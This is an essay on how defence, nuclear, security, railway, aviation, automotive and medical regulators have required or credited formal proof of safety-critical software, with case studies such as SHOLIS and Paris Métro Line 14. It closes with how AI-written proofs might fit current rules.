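Britain's Ministry of Defence made the boldest attempt to require proof. In April 1989 a minister told Parliament that the ministry was writing its own standard for safety-related software because no adequate one existed. When an MP asked whether formal methods would be mandatory, the minister replied that this would be settled by consultation (Hansard, 1989). In May the ministry published a draft, Defence Standard 00-55, that required contractors to formally specify and verify all safety-critical software. Several defence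 companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw it, according to *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020). Software suppliers claimed that this much formal specification and verification was unrealistic with the technology of the time.

The ministry issued it anyway in April 1991, as an interim standard. Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, noted that the standard made formal methods mandatory in a large and influential part of British industry. Chapman, in *Industrial Experience with SPARK*, lists its main requirements. A contractor had to write a formal specification, prove properties of both the specification and the code, and analyse the program's timing, memory use and information flow. An independent team had to check the work. Contractors still had to test the software, so proof was an additional cost.

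### What SHOLIS cost and what its proofs found

The ministry applied the standard to SHOLIS, the system that advises warship crews on helicopter landings. It sounds an alarm if sensor readings exceed the safe limits for the type of helicopter. King, Hammond and colleagues believe SHOLIS was the first project completed under the 1991 rules (*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, 2000).

Praxis, the company that built Tokeneer, wrote about 27,000 lines of Ada, not counting comments and annotations. The whole project took 19 person-years, including testing and management, and proof accounted for only 6.5% of the effort. At the labour cost in the 2014 seL4 paper, Tokeneer cost about $98 a line, compared with $362 for seL4.

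SHOLIS was cheaper partly because its engineers proved less. They proved code correct only where a fault could cause a catastrophe, such as the loss of an aircraft. They proved the rest free of run-time errors such as overflows, since a crash anywhere could stop the critical parts. Even in the critical code, they proved only selected safety properties of the top-level program. One procedure in the middle of the system had a postcondition of 315 lines, and a complete one for the scheduler would have been at least ten times as long. The strictest standard of its time led engineers to do roughly what supporters of proving only the critical parts recommend.

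The team recorded where it found faults. The first two columns come from King's earlier paper, *The Value of Verification*. The last column is a rough calculation from the project's total of 330 faults.

| Stage | Share of effort | Share of faults found | Faults per person-year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proofs about the specification | 2.5% | 16% | 110 |
| Unit testing | 25% | 16% | 11 |
| Proofs about the code | 4% | 5.5% | 24 |
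| Testing the whole system | 9.5% | 21.5% | 39 |

Most proofs about the specification checked that it gave an answer in every situation. Suppose an infusion pump's specification says that a key raises the rate by 10 and that the rate must never exceed 250. At 245, no result satisfies both rules, so the programmer has to guess what the key should do. The SHOLIS proofs exposed seven missing cases and eleven contradictions of this general kind.

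Two teams had reviewed the specification before the proofs began. The proofs then exposed 50 faults in it, while colleagues who spent similar effort writing test cases from the same document found four. King and colleagues credit the depth of understanding that a proof demands. The proofs were mostly handwritten and filled about 500 pages, and no proof checker verified them. In some cases the proof would have succeeded, but the engineer noticed while writing it that the specification described the wrong behaviour. A company that leaves such proofs entirely to an AI agent may lose some of that benefit.

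The proofs about the code revealed a path through the program that broke a safety rule. Once the developer understood this path, they could put the real system into an invalid state with a few button presses. But unit testing caught rounding errors in two critical calculations, which the proof tools of the time couldn't reason about precisely.

The comparison favours the specification proofs because they came first, when there were more faults to find, whereas the code proofs came after a lot of testing. Nobody compared how serious the faults were, and three of the four authors worked for Praxis, which sold the SPARK tools. Still, the difference from unit testing was tenfold, so these problems probably don't explain all of it.

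The customer didn't review any of the proofs. A separate team at Praxis checked a sample of the proofs about the specification and reviewed those about the code. On this project at least, the customer relied on the supplier to judge the kind of evidence the ministry had required.

### Why the ministry dropped the requirement

The full standard of 1997 kept the requirement for formal methods and used examples from SHOLIS. The ministry declared it obsolete on 29 April 2005, according to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014). By then the ministry had revised a companion standard, 00-56, to set goals and let contractors argue that they had met them. *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton, 2005) explains that this gave contractors more flexibility, especially if they used off-the-shelf components. Contractors who buy a finished component often have neither its source code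 nor a precise specification, so they can't easily prove anything about it.

The goals were too vague for software suppliers. Jolliffe reports that attempts to add guidance failed and that the obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The ministry brought 00-55 back in December 2014, but this time relied mainly on civil standards, as DE&S's *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015) explains. The Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021) keeps that approach and lets contractors justify other methods, so a contractor can still offer a proof but doesn't have to.

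SHOLIS showed that the requirement was realistic, at least for a small system and an unusually expert supplier. Praxis had bought the company that developed SPARK, and its proof engineers had several years' experience of formal methods. The project is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary supplier could have done. As the buyer, the ministry could also make proof a condition of the contract and pay for it in the price, which most safety regulators cannot do.

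### Proof added after the code was written

Britain's nuclear regulator made a similar demand much later in a project. Sizewell B was the first British reactor with a programmable emergency shutdown system. The American company Westinghouse had already written the software, about 100,000 lines, without a formal specification when the regulator decided that it needed formal verification. From 1989 to 1993, a British team translated the English specifications into mathematics by hand and used an analysis tool called MALPAS to compare the code with them.

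The team grew to more than 80 people and the work cost £7 million, or about £70 a line. Huang and colleagues put the effort at 250 person-years. That is two to four times as much labour per line as the whole of SHOLIS took, depending on how one counts Sizewell's lines, and it covered only the checking of existing code. In a review, the plant's owner blamed the cost largely on the translation.

Chapman describes another late attempt, on a safety-critical control system. The team generated its code with a design tool, tested it, and planned to convert it to SPARK afterwards to satisfy the regulations. The generated code broke SPARK's rules, progress slowed, and the finished system did not meet its requirements.

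A law that applied immediately to existing cars and pumps would require many such projects. AI agents have weakened this objection by proving properties of existing code such as xv6, though people still had to supply many of the specifications.

### The top grades in security

The US Department of Defense's 1985 standard, known as the Orange Book, graded the security of computer systems. For the top grade, A1, a maker had to write a mathematical model of the system's security policy and a formal specification of its design, and show that the design obeyed the policy. The maker could then argue informally, rather than prove, that the code matched the design. Formal work of this kind added about 58% to the development cost of the Standard Mail Guard's critical software.

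Only a handful of products earned A1, including Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure computer for controlling communications. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s on a kernel designed for A1. The company cancelled the kernel in 1990, when customers were already testing it, because it expected too few sales.

European governments had their own scheme, whose top grade was E6. Praxis built MULTOS CA, the smart-card security system, to this grade, but wrote only about 30% of it in SPARK. E6 required a programming language whose definition gave every statement an unambiguous meaning. Chapman, whose employer sold SPARK, thought SPARK was almost certainly the only industrial language that qualified. If he was right, anyone who wanted the grade had to buy from one company, which is a risk with any rule that demands very specialised tools.

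The Common Criteria replaced both schemes in the late 1990s. Level 7, the highest, requires a formal specification and a proof that the high-level design matches it, but still no proof about the code. Few products have reached it. Several were data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction, so their main security property is easy to specify. ProvenCore, a French microkernel, also reached level 7, and verifying it took three person-years, according to Huang and colleagues. Versions of Windows and Linux reached only level 4, which requires no formal proof.

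Makers also had little reason to seek higher grades. Since 2014 the countries in the scheme have generally recognised each other's certificates only up to level 2, or where a product meets a jointly agreed set of requirements. A maker could pay for the most demanding evaluation and still get no extra credit from foreign buyers. The grades were usually voluntary, so they mainly show that a label alone doesn't create a market for proof.

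### Paris Métro Line 14

Railways have done better, without making proof compulsory. EN 50128, the European standard for signalling software, had four integrity levels above the lowest grade. It "recommended" formal methods at the lower two and "highly recommended" them at the upper two. A company that didn't use a highly recommended technique had to explain what it used instead. European standards bodies published a successor, EN 50716, in 2023.

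The best-known project is the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. Its engineers wrote the safety-critical software in B, a method devised by Jean-Raymond Abrial. They began with an abstract specification and added detail in steps, proving each time that the new version conformed to the previous one. Once the result was detailed enough, a tool translated it into Ada.

By Abrial's figures, the engineers wrote 115,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada. The work required 27,800 proofs. Software found about 92% of these automatically, and people completed the rest in 7.1 person-months. The team skipped unit testing of the proved code. Engineers who worked with the method reported that nobody had found a bug in that code during later testing or in the first nine years of service.

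seL4's two refinement proofs took 11 person-years for less than a tenth as much code. The B figure leaves out the time spent writing the specifications and reorganising them so that the proofs would succeed, which was probably much longer. The logic of train control is also simpler than a kernel's, and its designers avoided features such as pointers. They dealt with hardware faults separately, using a processor that encodes its data so that it can detect corruption.

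The method also took less work with practice. Huang and colleagues report that an airport shuttle at Roissy, near Paris, has 158,000 lines of code. Abrial reported that people needed only 4.6 person-months to complete the proofs that proof software couldn't find.

The customer for Line 14, the Paris transport operator RATP, wanted proof that the software was correct. RATP had its own specialists in software safety and had used formal methods on an earlier line. The most important safety rules, such as keeping trains apart and keeping doors closed while a train moves, hardly change. A driverless train also runs on a track closed to most other traffic, so its software doesn't need to recognise pedestrians in images.

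### Aircraft makers can replace tests

Aviation regulators instead let companies choose proof and count it towards certification. The 1992 guidance for airborne software, DO-178B, did not require formal methods but accepted them as an alternative for some verification work, as Carreno (1993) explained in the mailing-list post *UK interim defence procurement standard 00-55*. Its successor, DO-178C, has had a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, since 2011.

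Suppose an aircraft contained the infusion pump's dose check, and its maker wanted to prove the check correct instead of testing it. Under DO-333 the maker would have to:

- write the requirement in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning;
- justify that the method never reports a property as true when it is false;
- state and justify every assumption, for example about the range of the inputs;
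- show that the proof also holds for the compiled code, if it was about the source code.

Tests normally also reveal code that no requirement calls for. A maker that drops these tests has to show in some other way that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code. It still has to test the software on the real hardware.

The tests are expensive enough to make this worthwhile. For the most critical software, a maker must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a pump starts only when the dose is within the limit and the door is closed, this takes three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one true. A large program contains thousands of such decisions, and engineers often have only one or two copies of the real hardware to test on.

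Lockheed reported that it saved 80% of its expected budget for such tests on the C-130J's mission computer. Chapman partly credits SPARK, because code reached testing with less than a tenth of the usual number of faults. In one case engineers worked for 30 person-days on a test rig without finding an error that SPARK's analyser found in about an hour. But the savings came from the simplest level of analysis, with no proof, and from Lockheed's well-organised development. They show that finding errors early can pay for itself under a strict testing regime, but not that full proof would.

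Certification credit for proof has attracted some companies, including Airbus and the developers of CompCert. The Military Aviation Authority (2015), part of the Ministry of Defence, which once required proof, now directs makers of British military aircraft to DO-178C and its appropriate supplements, which allow proof but do not require it.

Companies may also fear that a successful proof will become an obligation. Thomas heard this objection before NATS, which runs Britain's air traffic control, awarded the contract for a new system called iFACTS. Someone argued that if the regulator were offered formal proofs, it might then always require such strong evidence. NATS went ahead, and the supplier delivered the system using a formal specification and SPARK. If other companies have the same worry, giving credit for voluntary proofs will produce fewer of them than the savings alone would justify.

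### What current rules ask for

| Product | Main rule | What it asks about formal verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial controls | IEC 61508 | "Highly recommended" at the top integrity level, but not mandatory |
| Cars | ISO 26262 | "Recommended" at the top two of four levels; no recommendation for or against at the lower two |
| Medical devices | IEC 62304 and FDA guidance | No requirement |
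| General operating systems | None for safety | Nothing, unless a buyer asks for a high security grade |

At the top level of IEC 61508, a system in continuous use may fail dangerously at most once in 100 million hours. Jones and Thomas, who both favour formal methods, report that large European companies repeatedly frustrated attempts to make them mandatory at this level. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter on the standard, argues that nobody has reliably shown that following a particular process produces better software, because so much depends on how well people carry it out. A team could follow a recommendation to use a formal notation and still use it badly.

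ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, ranks formal verification of software units below static code analysis, which it highly recommends at every level. A carmaker can choose other methods from the same list and justify the combination. In the United States the standard is voluntary, and carmakers themselves certify that their cars meet federal safety rules.

IEC 62304 puts medical software in its strictest class if a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. The maker must then set criteria for checking each unit of the software, including for problems such as memory overflows and boundary conditions where relevant. The infusion pump's faulty multiplication is a boundary problem, but the standard lets the maker check for it with a test or a code review. The FDA issues non-binding guidance. In its 2023 guidance on device software, it asks makers of riskier devices for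 their test plans and results. Its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps recommends a safety assurance case, a structured argument that the pump is safe, which could include a proof.

### Memory safety and proofs written by AI

Since 2024, governments have pressed harder for memory safety than for proof. In February 2024 the White House's cyber director published *Back to the Building Blocks*, which urged companies to adopt memory-safe languages. It also recommended formal methods, especially for code that can't move to such a language. In January 2025 two US agencies, CISA and the FBI, advised makers of software for critical infrastructure to publish a memory-safety plan by the start of 2026 if their products used memory-unsafe languages. Neither document was binding.

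Under the European Union's binding Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 companies may not put most digital products, including operating systems, on the EU market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Cars and medical devices that already have their own EU rules are exempt. The Act doesn't require proof, but proving that code is memory-safe would rule out one large class of these vulnerabilities in that code.

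The main technical standards for cars, aircraft and medical devices date from before AI could write large proofs, so they have no specific rules for AI-written proofs. The aviation rules suggest how a regulator might treat them. Under those rules, a company normally has to qualify a tool, or show that it is trustworthy, if the tool replaces a check and nobody verifies its output. A proof checker verifies an AI agent's proof, so by this logic the company would have to qualify the checker but not the agent. People would still have to review the specification.

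### Whether cars and medical devices are like trains

Four conditions seem to have helped proof succeed: stable specifications, a small number of suppliers, a customer or regulator able to judge the evidence, and permission to skip the tests that proof replaces. Line 14 had all four. SHOLIS had a clear specification and expert staff, but the customer didn't review the proofs, and the engineers still spent a quarter of the project's effort on unit testing. There are too few cases to tell which condition matters most.

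A specification's precision may matter more than its stability. When Praxis built an earlier air traffic system for NATS, the customer changed its requirements hundreds of times. Engineers could trace each change from the formal specification to the affected code, and Praxis was confident enough to promise to repair major faults free of charge for five years.

Carmakers meet few of the conditions. The rules for a brake controller are fairly stable, but nobody can specify how a car should recognise a pedestrian. Many suppliers write the software, some won't share their code, and carmakers update it often. In the United States no regulator reviews the software before a car goes on sale, and ISO 26262 calls for thorough testing even when a carmaker supplies a proof. Requiring proof only for brake and throttle controllers would avoid the pedestrian problem, but it would still take a regulator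 with enough staff to review the specifications.

Infusion pumps are closer to trains. A dose limit rarely changes and takes a few lines to specify. The FDA reviews most new pumps before sale and has already worked on a public pump design. The main difficulty is that the industry has many small companies, and few of them could match Praxis's expertise, but they could share a proved controller or a standard specification. Credit for proof is the condition the FDA could most easily create itself. The agency could accept a machine-checked proof of the dose check in place of unit-test results, provided the maker still tested the finished pump.
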